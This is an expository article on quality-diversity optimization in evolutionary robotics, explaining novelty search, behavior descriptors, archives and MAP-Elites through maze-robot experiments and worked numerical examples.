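# Quality-Diversity Archives and Behavior Descriptors as Maps of What Agents Can Do

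## Policies, behaviors and the search for variety

Quality-diversity optimization is a family of search methods that produce many solutions to a problem in one run, each different in kind from the rest and as good as the search could make it. An ordinary optimizer returns a single solution. According to the review chapter *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), these methods usually produce a few thousand solutions, which differ along a few features that the user picks beforehand. The methods and most of their vocabulary come from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed robot controllers by trial and selection instead of writing them by hand.

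### A robot in a maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a simulated robot simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The robot is an agent, something that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions. Four radar sensors act as a rough compass, each firing when the goal lies within its slice of the surroundings. A small neural network multiplies the sensor readings by adjustable weights and combines the results into two outputs, which turn and drive the robot. This rule for turning readings into actions is the robot's policy, and the weights are the policy's parameters. Changing the weights can make the robot drive differently, even with the same body and sensors.

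Nobody can tell how a policy drives by looking at its weights, so the experimenter has to run it. The robot starts from a fixed point and has a fixed time in which to move. The record of its states and actions over that time is the trajectory. A fitness function then reduces the trajectory to one number, the fitness. Lehman and Stanley used

f = b − d,

where d is the distance from the robot to the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. A robot that stops within five units of the goal counts as having solved the maze.

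Evolutionary search raises this number without using any explanation of why a policy scores as it does. It runs and scores each network in a random starting population. Networks with higher scores are more likely to be selected as parents. Offspring are copies with small random changes to the parameters (mutations), and some mix two parents (crossover). The offspring are then run in the maze, and the cycle repeats for tens or hundreds of thousands of runs. In the version that Lehman and Stanley used, networks start small and grow because mutation can also add nodes and connections.

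Such methods suit black-box problems, where one can measure how well a candidate does but has no formula to differentiate. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe these methods' weak point as their reliance on the rule of thumb that random changes to good solutions lead to better ones, which is not always true.

### Deception

Suppose a dead end runs almost up to the goal and stops at a wall. A robot that drives into it has high fitness because it finishes close to the goal in a straight line, even though any passable route from there is long. A mutant that backs out and starts on the detour finishes farther away, scores lower and leaves no offspring. The population therefore gathers at the end of the dead end, which is a local optimum, a point from which every small change lowers the score although much better solutions exist elsewhere.

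Deception occurs when raising the score leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the victim pulls. To escape, the victim must first push the fingers further in. They call the intermediate states a search must pass through "stepping stones", and they object that objective functions often give these states no credit. For example, Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, observe that a simulated biped is hard to train unless the trainer first hangs it from a string. Without the string, it falls over on every attempt, and the falls hide any improvement in how it swings its legs.

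The maze experiments show how severe deception can be. On the harder of two maps, search by fitness solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A control that assigned fitness at random solved it in 4 of 40, so the score was no more useful there than chance. On the easier map, which also had deceptive dead ends, search by fitness succeeded in all 40 runs and the random control in 21. The robot, the algorithm and the fitness formula were the same on both maps, so how deceptive a score is depends on the problem it is applied to.

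One workaround is to train the agent on easier tasks of increasing difficulty. This requires someone to know already which tasks lead to the goal, and for an ambitious goal, perhaps nobody does.

### Variety of parameters and variety of behavior

Another remedy, much older than quality diversity, is to keep the population varied so that it cannot all converge in one place. Fitness sharing, for example, lowers the scores of individuals that have many close neighbors. Classical methods mostly measured closeness by comparing parameters, which are a poor guide to what an agent does. If a network has two hidden units and they are swapped along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the robot behaves exactly as before. In slides from 2019, Clune objected that variety in parameter space "might not produce new behaviors" and does not solve the problem of deception.

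Comparing behaviors gets around this. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* benchmarked the main ways of doing so on three tasks, with two ways of encoding the controller, and found a substantial improvement whatever the task or encoding. It also raised the lasting question of whether the comparison has to fit the task. In that benchmark, a generic measure based on the Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two sequences differ) did at least as well as measures that experts had designed for the task.

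A second reason to look at behavior is that there are fewer behaviors than networks to search. If networks can grow, the number of possible networks is effectively infinite, but the robot can come to rest in only so many places. If the experimenter looks only at where the robot finishes, all the networks that take it to the same spot count as one behavior. Lehman and Stanley base much of their argument on this reduction, since it makes searching through behaviors feasible where enumerating networks would be hopeless.

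### Descriptors, archives and capabilities

To compare behaviors a program needs numbers. A behavior descriptor is a short vector computed from a trajectory that specifies what kind of behavior it was. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley took the two coordinates of the final position. *AutoQD* (2025) gives the general form as a function

desc: Π → B,

where Π is the set of policies and B, the behavior space, is a set of vectors of k numbers. (When the simulation involves no chance and the start is fixed, each policy has exactly one trajectory, so a function of the trajectory is also a function of the policy.) For the maze robot k is 2 and B is simply the floor plan. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) also uses a moving robot's final position as its example. For a six-legged walker, Clune's slides give a descriptor with k equal to 6: the share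 of time that each leg spends on the ground. Papers also call descriptors behavior characterizations, features or measures.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues distinguish a run's descriptor, which typically describes how a solution solves the problem, from its fitness, which measures how well. The descriptor is a choice, and it can hide differences between behaviors. If the descriptor is the final position, two robots that reach the same corner count as the same, even if one hugs the wall and the other cuts across open floor. Treating different behaviors as one because their descriptors match is called conflation. Lehman and Stanley did this deliberately in the maze because they cared where the robot ended up, not how it got there.

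An archive is a collection of policies, each filed by its descriptor. In the simplest design, the user divides the behavior space into cells, such as a ten-by-ten grid of squares on the maze floor. Each cell holds at most one policy, the elite, which is the fittest found so far with a descriptor in that cell. Coverage is the share of cells that are occupied, so 60 occupied squares out of 100 give a coverage of 60%. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' fitness. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still uses these definitions, and presents most current algorithms as one common loop with different ways of producing new candidates. Some archives have no grid and admit a policy if its descriptor is far enough from every stored descriptor, or if the policy beats its nearest neighbors.

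The fitness measure has to suit the descriptor. If the descriptor is a robot's final position, distance to the goal would be a nearly useless fitness measure, because all robots that stop in the same square are about equally far from the goal. The time or energy each robot uses on the way would distinguish between them better.

A behavior is what happened in a run, while a capability is something an agent can do reliably under some condition, whether or not anyone has tested for it. An elite in the north-east square shows that one policy ended up there once, from one starting point, but not whether it can get there from somewhere else. The same robot may also be good at something that doesn't affect where it stops, such as keeping clear of the walls, and this descriptor doesn't measure that capability.

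### Optimization and illumination

Write θ for the parameters of a policy and f(θ) for its fitness. Optimization looks for the one θ with the highest f(θ). Quality diversity sets a larger problem:

for every b in B, find the θ with the highest f(θ) among those with desc(θ) = b.

Mouret and Clune call algorithms of this second type illumination algorithms, because the result shows how much fitness is attainable in each region of the behavior space. In their example of robot design, an optimizer that searches for speed returns the fastest robot. An illumination algorithm with height and weight as its features returns the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, and so on through the grid, including designs that are slow compared with the overall winner. The user can see how much speed is lost with extra weight. Anyone who wants only the winner can still take the best elite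 in the archive, so illumination includes optimization as a special case.

Multimodal optimization, an older practice, looks for several peaks of the fitness function at once, usually in parameter space. Quality diversity aims to fill a cell even when the best policy in it is not at a peak.

Running a separate search for each cell is wasteful because a policy's descriptor is unknown until after the run. We cannot ask for a policy that stops at a given point; we can only try policies and see where they stop. A separate search would throw away every candidate that landed in the wrong cell, whereas a joint search files it where it landed, and there it may be the best so far. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues call it the central hypothesis of the field that solving all the problems together is faster than solving them one by one, because good solutions for neighboring cells are likely to resemble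 each other. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) traces the need for specialized algorithms to the same gap between solutions and behaviors, since the search moves through solutions but the desired variety is in behaviors.

It is less settled whether searching for variety lowers the quality of the best solution found. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, bred virtual creatures for movement. When creatures competed only with others of similar build, more working body types survived, but the fittest were less fit than those from open competition. Mouret and Clune report that on a pattern-recognition task for neural networks, the illumination algorithm also found the better single solution. They describe these experiments as preliminary and think the result is probably due to the task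 being deceptive. The two findings are compatible if searching for variety improves the best solution when direct optimization gets stuck, but lowers its quality when direct optimization works well.

### Two things an archive can map

A trajectory depends on both the policy and the situation it runs in, including the layout of the maze, the starting point, and the behavior of other agents. An archive can hold the policy fixed and vary the situation, or the reverse.

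The first kind of archive stores policies that are all run in the same situation. The maze archive above is an example, as are most classical archives, such as collections of gaits for six-legged robots. A filled cell means that some setting of the parameters produces that behavior. The whole archive maps what the policies in a search space can do, and each point may belong to a different policy.

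The second kind holds one trained policy fixed and stores situations. Each situation's descriptor may draw on the situation itself (how many walls the maze has) or on what the agent did in it (whether it crashed). A filled cell here means that this agent behaves in this way in at least one situation. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses quality diversity this way to look for varied inputs that make a policy under test fail.

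The difference matters when evaluating a finished agent. If an archive of policies contains a thousand gaits, each gait comes from a different controller, and the controller that a company installs in its robot may produce only one of them. Evaluating that robot requires the second kind of archive, which records what a single policy can do. An archive of policies is relevant to what further training or a change of parameters could produce.

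### A short history

Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 and described it in full in 2011. It selects for behavior unlike any seen before and ignores the goal. Novelty search with local competition, the method behind the virtual creatures, also appeared in 2011 and selected for performance as well as novelty. Its archive still only recorded where the search had been. Cully and Mouret then made the archive the result of the search, replacing an entry whenever a better one of the same kind was found. Mouret and Clune described MAP-Elites, which keeps the best policy found for each cell of a grid, in a preprint of April 2015, and the name "quality diversity" came into use shortly afterwards. More recently the method has spread to language models. Mouret's web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists two cases, Meta's use of Rainbow Teaming to search for adversarial prompts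 against its Llama 3 model and Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that looks for new mathematical results.

In nearly all of this work, a person decides before the search begins which differences between behaviors count. The search may still find a policy that nobody would have designed, in a cell that everyone expected to stay empty. It is less clear that the search can find a capability that nobody thought to measure, because an archive might show only the differences its descriptor already encodes. It is an open question how far that changes when a model learns the descriptor from the agents' own data, or when a language model judges which behaviors are different.

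## Novelty search: rewarding behavior unlike any seen before

An experimenter can stop rewarding closeness to the goal if it misleads the search. Novelty search keeps the evolutionary algorithm but replaces the fitness score with a measure of how far a policy's behavior is from the behaviors the search has already produced. Lehman and Stanley use novelty as a proxy for the stepping stones that nobody can list in advance. The robot that backs out of the dead end can now reproduce if it stops somewhere new.

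### The novelty score

The score measures how sparsely the search has visited the part of behavior space around a new behavior. Let x be the descriptor of a new policy, and let μ₁ to μₖ be the k descriptors nearest to it among those of the current population and the archive. The novelty of x is its mean distance to them:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

The experimenter chooses both k and the distance measure. In the maze, the measure was the squared straight-line distance between final positions, and k was 15.

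To see how the score behaves in a smaller case, suppose three earlier robots stopped at A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (20, 0), and each new robot is compared only with these three.

| New robot | Squared distance to A | to B | to C | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, stops at (3, 4) | 25 | 16 | 305 | 16 | 20.5 |
| Q, stops at (20, 1) | 401 | 290 | 1 | 1 | 145.5 |
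| R, stops at (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 361 | 1 | 2.5 |

Q stopped right beside C, so with k = 1 it looks like a near copy. But C was alone in that part of the maze, so with k = 2 the second neighbor is far away and Q gets the highest score of the three. A larger k makes the score reflect how crowded the region is, rather than only whether some earlier robot stopped nearby.

Q's high score doesn't last. If the next robot stops at (21, 1), Q will have two neighbors one unit away, and its score will drop from 145.5 to 1 even though Q drives exactly as before. Any region that fills up loses its reward in this way, so the population moves to other regions.

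Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Run the new policies and compute their descriptors.
2. Score each descriptor against the current population and the archive.
3. Add a descriptor to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold, ρ_min.
4. Pick the highest-scoring policies as parents, and mutate and cross them to get new candidates.

The maze experiments started with a threshold of 6.0. At that value, with k = 2, P and Q would enter the archive and R would not. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) describes how the threshold then changes. It rises by a fixed percentage when too many behaviors have entered the archive over the last few generations and falls when none have. The archive serves as a memory. Without it, a population could leave a region and later be rewarded for discovering it again.

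None of the four steps refers to the goal. The program checks whether each robot has reached it, but uses the result only to end the search. The robots keep their radar sensors, so a policy can steer by the goal's direction, but it gets no reward for doing so.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a robot eventually runs out of easy, useless ways to be different, because physics and walls limit what it can do. A two-legged robot at first earns rewards for falling over in new ways. Once it has exhausted those, the only new thing left to do is stay upright for longer.

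### Results in the maze

Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search on the same two mazes with the same settings, again 40 times on each. On the hard maze, it succeeded in 39 runs, compared with 3 for search by fitness and 4 for random selection. Those 39 runs took 35,109 evaluations on average.

On the medium maze, the easier of the two, both novelty search and search by fitness succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed fewer evaluations, averaging 18,274 against 56,334. The counts varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20,447 and 48,705 respectively, but the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Novelty search also produced smaller networks, with about 25 connections on average against 67.

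Novelty search had no more information about each robot's run than fitness-based search did, because both scores depend only on where the robot stopped. Fitness compares that position with the goal, and novelty compares it with the positions of other robots. In plots from typical runs, the final positions cluster around the dead ends under fitness-based search but spread fairly evenly through the maze under novelty search.

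A second task, walking on two legs in a physics simulation, needed a richer descriptor because two very different gaits can end at the same place. Lehman and Stanley recorded the position of the robot's center of mass once a second for 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, while those from fitness-based search walked 2.88. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs ended with a gait of fewer than four steps, since lunging forward and falling scores better than a clumsy first attempt at a rhythmic gait. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs.

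### Changing what counts as different

In all these experiments, the authors had picked a descriptor that suited the task. To see how much this choice mattered, they went back to the hard maze and varied the descriptor.

They first lengthened the descriptor by recording the robot's position at up to 200 evenly spaced moments, which gives a vector of up to 400 numbers. Two robots that reach the same corner by different routes then count as different. Performance didn't drop significantly, even at 400 dimensions, although the number of possible behaviors grows exponentially with the length of the vector and the search could have spent its time on variations of pointless routes.

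Lehman and Stanley attribute this to how their algorithm, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), grows networks. Chaotic routes usually require large networks, so the search finds simpler and more regular routes first.

A simpler reason may be that most of the 400-dimensional space is out of reach. A robot can't jump across the maze between two samples, so each position lies close to the one before. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, saw a similar effect in a swarm of robots that had to gather. Their descriptor had 50 numbers, but the behaviors that novelty search visited differed from one another much less than random vectors of that length would. Whatever the reason, the result covers only one way of lengthening a descriptor. All 400 numbers described positions in the maze, and the last two still gave the place where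 the robot stopped. Adding 398 numbers unrelated to navigation might have produced a different result.

Next they made the descriptor coarser. They laid a grid over the maze and used the center of the square where a robot stopped as its descriptor. They tried 24 grids, from 2 by 2 up to 2²⁴ by 2²⁴, with 40 runs on each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The 4-by-4 grid, which has only 16 possible descriptors, was the slowest, averaging 117,107 evaluations, about three times the original figure. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Selection among robots that stop in the same square is random because they share a descriptor, but as soon as one stops in an empty square, it scores highly and the search continues from there.

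The third change used fitness as the descriptor, so a robot's behavior was just its distance from the goal. Novelty search then rewarded distances that no earlier robot had reached. It solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

This descriptor can take far more values than the 16 of the coarse grid, yet it did much worse because of which robots it groups together. A square of the grid contains places that are near each other, but the places at a given distance from the goal form a circle, and points on opposite sides of it may be in unrelated parts of the maze. Suppose one robot ends at the tip of a dead end, 20 units from the goal, and another ends partway along the correct route, also 20 units away. If the search reached the dead end first, it treats the second robot as not novel and gives it few offspring, although only that robot's descendants were likely to reach the goal.

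The paper is inconsistent about the baseline for this comparison. It first reports 3 successes out of 40 for search by fitness in the hard maze, but gives 4 when comparing that result with the 11 successes for novelty of fitness. The 4 may be a slip, since that was the count for random selection. The paper's one-tailed Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 if the baseline is 4 and about 0.02 if it is 3. A two-tailed test doubles both values, and with a baseline of 4 the difference would no longer pass the usual 0.05 level. It is therefore fairly uncertain that novelty of fitness beats fitness, but novelty of fitness clearly falls far short of novelty of position, which had 39 successes.

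In the last experiment, Lehman and Stanley kept the same descriptor but removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that a robot could drive out into a large empty area. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. Outside the maze, a robot can score well on novelty by heading off at a slightly new angle, which takes no skill at avoiding walls. In the closed maze, the walls happened to make better navigation the easiest way to reach somewhere new, and much of novelty search's success there came from this.

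### When conflation does harm

The authors conclude that the amount of conflation poorly predicts how well the search will do. Conflation does harm when it hides the intermediate behaviors that lead onward. The coarse grid merged thousands of final positions, but a robot that got further along the route still ended in a different square from one that hadn't. Using fitness as the descriptor, by contrast, merged the route with the dead end. When an aspect of behavior has no bearing on the goal, they think it is probably better to merge its variations than to search through them.

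Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, made this idea more exact by asking whether two policies behave alike according to the descriptor and whether they have the same descendant fitness probability, the chance that a policy's descendants will reach a given fitness. A descriptor should avoid treating policies as alike when their prospects are very different, as it does with the dead-end robot and the robot on the route. Two robots that reach the same corner by different paths, with equal prospects from there, can share a descriptor without harm.

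Nobody knows a policy's prospects beforehand. In the maze one can look at the map and see that position matters, but in other problems the useful intermediate steps may look nothing like the result. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, give an example from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. One line of pictures produced a skull after 74 generations, from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Someone designing a descriptor for skulls would have had no reason to make it distinguish a donut from a dish. The maze experiments therefore show why a descriptor worked or failed, but not how to choose one for a problem whose solution is unknown.

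### Toward even sampling of behavior space

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behavior space, which would explain several of the results above. They model the process and check the model against a standard novelty search experiment.

This would be useful because a program can draw network weights at random but not behaviors, and evenly drawn weights don't produce evenly spread behaviors. Novelty search uses feedback to correct the imbalance. Networks whose final positions fall in crowded areas get low scores and produce few offspring, while those in sparse areas get high scores and produce more offspring, which fill the gaps.

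On this reading, the time needed to reach a goal depends on how much of the reachable space the goal occupies. If it occupies 1% of the space, evenly spread samples hit it about once in 100 tries. If the space were a hundred times larger, they would hit the same goal about once in 10,000 tries. This fits what happened when the outer walls were removed. It also fits the results with coarse grids, because sampling 16 squares evenly still sends robots into every part of the maze.

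The argument depends on conditions that don't always hold. The reachable space must be bounded, because no uniform distribution exists on an infinite plane. A time limit on each run is enough to bound it, though the space may still be huge. The search must also run long enough to approach its limiting distribution, and an experimenter with a fixed budget may stop well before that.

Small changes to a policy should also produce small changes in behavior. If they don't, the offspring of a policy in a sparse region may land anywhere, and the feedback fails. In *Selection-Expansion*, Chenu, Perrin and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing diversity-seeking algorithms with motion-planning algorithms, which look for a path through a space of positions. When similar policies led to similar outcomes, the diversity algorithms tended to share the planners' ability to explore. Otherwise, they lost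 that ability, and their performance depended strongly on extra rules, such as filters that discard some of the policies already tried.

The distance measure must also suit the space. Two points on either side of a thin wall are close in a straight line, but a robot may have to drive a long way between them. If novelty is measured by straight-line distance, the first robot to get behind the wall scores as only slightly novel, even if the search took a long time to produce it.

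In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) find that constant re-scoring favors policies whose offspring tend to behave differently from their parents, as well as policies whose own behavior is new. If a policy's offspring all behave much as it does, that behavior soon stops being novel, and its line loses out to others. This pressure persists even when the behavior space is bounded.

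Samples can be evenly spread only with respect to a particular descriptor. Robots spread evenly over the maze floor may not be evenly spread over routes or driving speeds. Even squaring one coordinate would change which sets of samples count as uniform. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical treatment of learning agents, raises this dependence on the descriptor as an objection to the method. Because a person chooses the function that defines behavior, the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on that person's beliefs.

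### The number of neighbors and the archive

Most later work copied Lehman and Stanley's k of 15 without testing it. Gomes and colleagues tested that choice and several others on six mazes, ranging from the familiar hard maze to an open one in which 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant to the solution. With a population of 200, they tried six values of k from 1 to 199, each with three kinds of archive: one that stayed empty, one that added the most novel policies of every generation, and one that added policies at random. They ran each combination 30 times per maze.

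They measured how often a run solved its maze and also how evenly it explored. For the second measure they divided the reachable space into 100 equal regions and computed

U = 1 − JSD(P, Q),

where P is the share of all tested robots that stopped in each region, Q is the uniform distribution, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Perfectly even exploration would give U = 1. In their plots the averages stay below about 0.7 for every setting, so runs of ordinary length end well short of the uniform limit that the theory describes.

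The value of k mattered less than the choice of archive. For every type of archive, 15 was either the best value or not significantly worse than the best. Randomly chosen policies made a better archive than the most novel ones, giving more even exploration at every value of k and less sensitivity to k. This goes against the original design, although the study's novelty-based archive added a fixed number of policies per generation instead of using a moving threshold. Lehman and Stanley had argued for random selection in 2010 because storing only the most novel policies may penalize regions that deserve further exploration.

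It is less clear whether the archive is needed. With k = 5 and no archive, the success rate was not significantly different from that of the best settings that used an archive. With k = 199 and no archive, which compares each policy with the entire population, results were significantly worse than with any other setting. Salehi et al. (2021), reviewing several archive-free methods, judge that archives make the novelty estimate more reliable and the coverage more uniform. They also warn that a novelty-based search can cycle through behaviors it has already visited. Both views can hold if a run can reach the goal without an archive but needs one to cover the space evenly.

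The archive doesn't have to be large. Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries on the hard maze, with each new entry replacing the oldest, and still solved the maze in all 40 runs with no significant loss of speed. Gomes and colleagues found that the archive's growth rate made no significant difference to success.

They also found that more mutation made exploration less even, with a correlation of −0.96 between mutation rate and uniformity when they used NEAT. A plain genetic algorithm with fixed-size networks did as well as NEAT when each used its best mutation rate. This weakens the idea that novelty search depends on growing networks, but these runs used only the two-number descriptor, so the result may not hold for the 400-number one.

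Novelty search does not reward improvements to a behavior it has already found. If the descriptor records only where a robot stops, a faster route to the same place earns no extra novelty. Lehman and Stanley suggest optimizing promising behaviors for an ordinary objective afterwards, or rewarding novelty and fitness together. When Gomes and colleagues tested the second option, two methods solved the mazes significantly more often than pure novelty search. One added the two scores with equal weight, and the other treated them as separate objectives and explored only slightly less evenly. Both still compare each policy's fitness with that of the whole population, so an excellent policy for one type of behavior can lose to a mediocre policy for a type that scores higher. Novelty search with local competition avoids this by comparing fitness only among policies that behave similarly.

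## MAP-Elites: keeping the best example of each kind of behavior

Like novelty search with local competition, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) compares fitness only among similar individuals, but it uses a fixed grid to decide which ones compete.

### Novelty search with local competition

Lehman and Stanley's older method calculates an individual's novelty from its 15 nearest neighbors and gives it a second score equal to the number of those neighbors with lower fitness. A slow creature that outruns 14 of its 15 neighbors therefore gets the same second score as a fast creature that outruns 14 of its neighbors.

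The algorithm treats novelty and the local score as separate objectives instead of adding them together. One individual ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A third objective favored variety in the encoded plans the program used to build the creatures.

In the virtual-creature experiment, fitness was the distance traveled. The descriptor consisted of height, mass and number of active joints, so it described bodies rather than behavior. Lehman and Stanley compared four versions of the search, each with 1,000 creatures over 500 generations. Novelty alone produced varied bodies that couldn't move. Local competition covered the range of body types about as well, with creatures that could move. Averaged over all body types, it also came closest to the best fitness that any run had reached for each type.

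Novelty with open competition produced a fitter best creature than local competition did, but search by fitness alone did not significantly beat local competition even on this measure. A typical run with local competition ended with a tall one-legged hopper, a heavy crab-like creature and two distinct four-legged walkers in the same population.

### The algorithm

The default version of MAP-Elites that Mouret and Clune describe has seven steps:

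1. Choose a fitness measure and a few features to serve as the descriptor. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, which together form a grid of cells.
2. Create a batch of random solutions, run them, and file each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several land in one cell, keep only the fittest.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its elite.
4. Mutate the copy, cross it with another elite, or do both.
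5. Run the new candidate and record its descriptor and fitness.
6. Look up the candidate's cell. If the cell is empty, insert the candidate. If the occupant has lower fitness, replace it. Otherwise, reject the candidate.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget runs out.

In this example, a robot moves through a maze whose floor is 30 units square, and the descriptor is its final position. Dividing each side into three 10-unit intervals gives nine cells. Fitness is the battery charge left at the end of the run, from 0 to 100. The first two policies below are random and the other three are offspring.

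| Candidate | Origin | Final position | Fitness | Cell | Result | Sum of elites' fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | (4, 6) | 50 | southwest | inserted | 50 |
| 2 | random | (8, 3) | 40 | southwest | rejected | 50 |
| 3 | mutant of 1 | (14, 7) | 30 | south | inserted | 80 |
| 4 | mutant of 3 | (9, 2) | 60 | southwest | replaces 1 | 90 |
| 5 | mutant of 4 | (16, 12) | 20 | center | inserted | 110 |

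Candidate 3 uses more charge than its parent, and a search for the highest fitness would probably have dropped it. MAP-Elites keeps it because the south cell is empty. Its offspring, candidate 4, then beats the policy that started the line. Candidate 5 enters with the lowest fitness. In the next round, the program picks each of the three elites with the same probability, regardless of fitness.

### What the grid changes

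Finding a candidate's cell takes one division per feature. The position (14, 7) belongs in the second column and the first row because 14/10 lies between 1 and 2, and 7/10 between 0 and 1. The program then compares the candidate only with the elite in that cell, which takes the same time whether the archive holds ten elites or a million. Novelty search with local competition has to find nearest neighbors instead. Mouret and Clune give the running time of that search as O(n log n) per generation, which grows somewhat faster than the number of individuals n.

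The grid also keeps competition local. Early in a run of the older method, an individual's 15 nearest neighbors may be very different from it because there are few others. The method then uses the local scores to rank the whole population. An individual that beats 9 neighbors scores lower on that objective than one elsewhere that beats 14, so the search may neglect the first one's region for a while. MAP-Elites keeps an improvement in one cell regardless of what happens in the others.

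MAP-Elites has no population apart from its archive. It draws parents from the stored elites, and a filled cell never becomes empty again. Novelty search keeps an archive separate from its population. According to Mouret and Clune, that archive reduces cycling between regions but doesn't eliminate it, and it adds more settings to tune.

*Quality Diversity* (2016), which compares such methods in mazes, raises two concerns about this simple design. Because every elite is equally likely to reproduce, the search doesn't favor rare behaviors and may be slow to find new ones. Strict replacement may also stall the search if every route to a better policy in a cell leads through worse ones. Rejecting candidate 2, for instance, also eliminated any descendants it might have had.

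*Quality Diversity* therefore adds one variant that favors novel elites as parents and another that gives each cell a second slot, which a less fit candidate has a 30% chance of entering. Mouret and Clune had already tried several ways of favoring some cells over others, but in their preliminary experiments none did better than choosing cells with equal probability.

### Measuring an archive

Let m(c) be the fitness of the elite that one run left in cell c, and let M(c) be the highest fitness that any run of any method in the comparison reached there. Mouret and Clune define four measures:

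- **Global performance** is the highest fitness in the run divided by the highest fitness from any run of any method.
- **Global reliability** is the average of m(c)/M(c) over all cells that at least one run filled, with 0 for each cell that this run left empty.
- **Precision** is the same average taken only over the cells that this run filled.
- **Coverage** is the number of cells that this run filled divided by the number that at least one run filled.

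Coverage in this sense leaves out cells that no run ever filled, so it can be higher than the plain share of occupied cells.

Suppose that five of the nine cells in the maze example have held a policy in at least one run of any method. The best recorded fitness is 80 in the southwest, 60 in the south, 80 in the center, and 75 and 40 in two other cells. The ratios of the fitness in the table's run to these records are 60/80 = 0.75, 30/60 = 0.5 and 20/80 = 0.25, which add up to 1.5. The run's global reliability is 1.5/5 = 0.3, its precision 1.5/3 = 0.5, its coverage 3/5 = 0.6 and its global performance 60/80 = 0.75. By definition, reliability equals precision times coverage.

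All four measures depend on which methods are compared. If another method reached a sixth cell, this run's coverage would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 even though its own archive had not changed.

The QD-score, which Pugh and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the sum of the elites' fitness. In the example, it is 60 + 30 + 20 = 110. *Quality Diversity* likens the QD-score to global reliability, but calculating the QD-score requires no record of what other methods achieved. *GAE* (2026), on evolving programs for scientific discovery, notes that the QD-score never falls under strict replacement, as the last column of the table illustrates. This holds only if fitness is never negative, because a policy with a fitness of −5 would lower the sum by entering an empty cell.

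Different archives can have the same QD-score. For example, two elites with a fitness of 55 each also total 110. The score also depends on cell size. With intervals of 5 units instead of 10, candidate 1 would no longer share a cell with candidates 2 and 4, so the same five candidates would leave four elites and a QD-score of 50 + 60 + 30 + 20 = 160. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed measures that avoid this artificial division into cells, including a Continuous Quality Diversity score.

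### Neural networks and a soft arm

Mouret and Clune's largest map covers neural networks connected to a retina of eight pixels. Each network receives all 256 possible patterns and must detect whether the left and right halves both contain an object, meaning one of a set of chosen patterns. Its fitness is the share of patterns it classifies correctly. The map's two features are the network's connection cost, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, and its modularity, which measures how far it divides into clusters with few links between them. The grid is 512 by 512, or 262,144 cells.

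Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites and three controls 20 times each. The controls were random sampling, novelty search with local competition, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selects for fitness. For each control, they recorded every candidate and kept the best one per cell. MAP-Elites scored significantly higher than each control on all four measures (p < 10⁻⁷).

The paper's main text gives a budget of 10,000 evaluations for this experiment, but its Methods section lists an initial batch of 20,000 followed by 10,000 rounds of 2,000, or about 20 million in total. The 10,000 in the main text is probably the number of rounds, since the initial batch alone is larger. Twenty million evaluations is about 76 per cell. The runs started on a coarser grid and reached full resolution halfway through.

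Random sampling covered more cells than novelty search with local competition, even though that method rewards novelty in the same two features. Mouret and Clune can't explain this and want tests with a wider range of settings, so poor tuning may account for part of the method's lower coverage. MAP-Elites also didn't lead on every measure. In another experiment, with simulated soft-robot bodies, its precision was significantly lower than that of the controls, which had concentrated on far fewer cells.

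Mouret and Clune also tested MAP-Elites on a physical arm made of three servos joined by flexible washing-machine drain pipes. It is hard to simulate, so every evaluation used the real arm. Each solution was a set of three joint angles. The only feature was the horizontal position of the arm's tip in a camera image, divided into 64 cells, and fitness was the tip's height. The finished archive traces the upper edge of the arm's reach.

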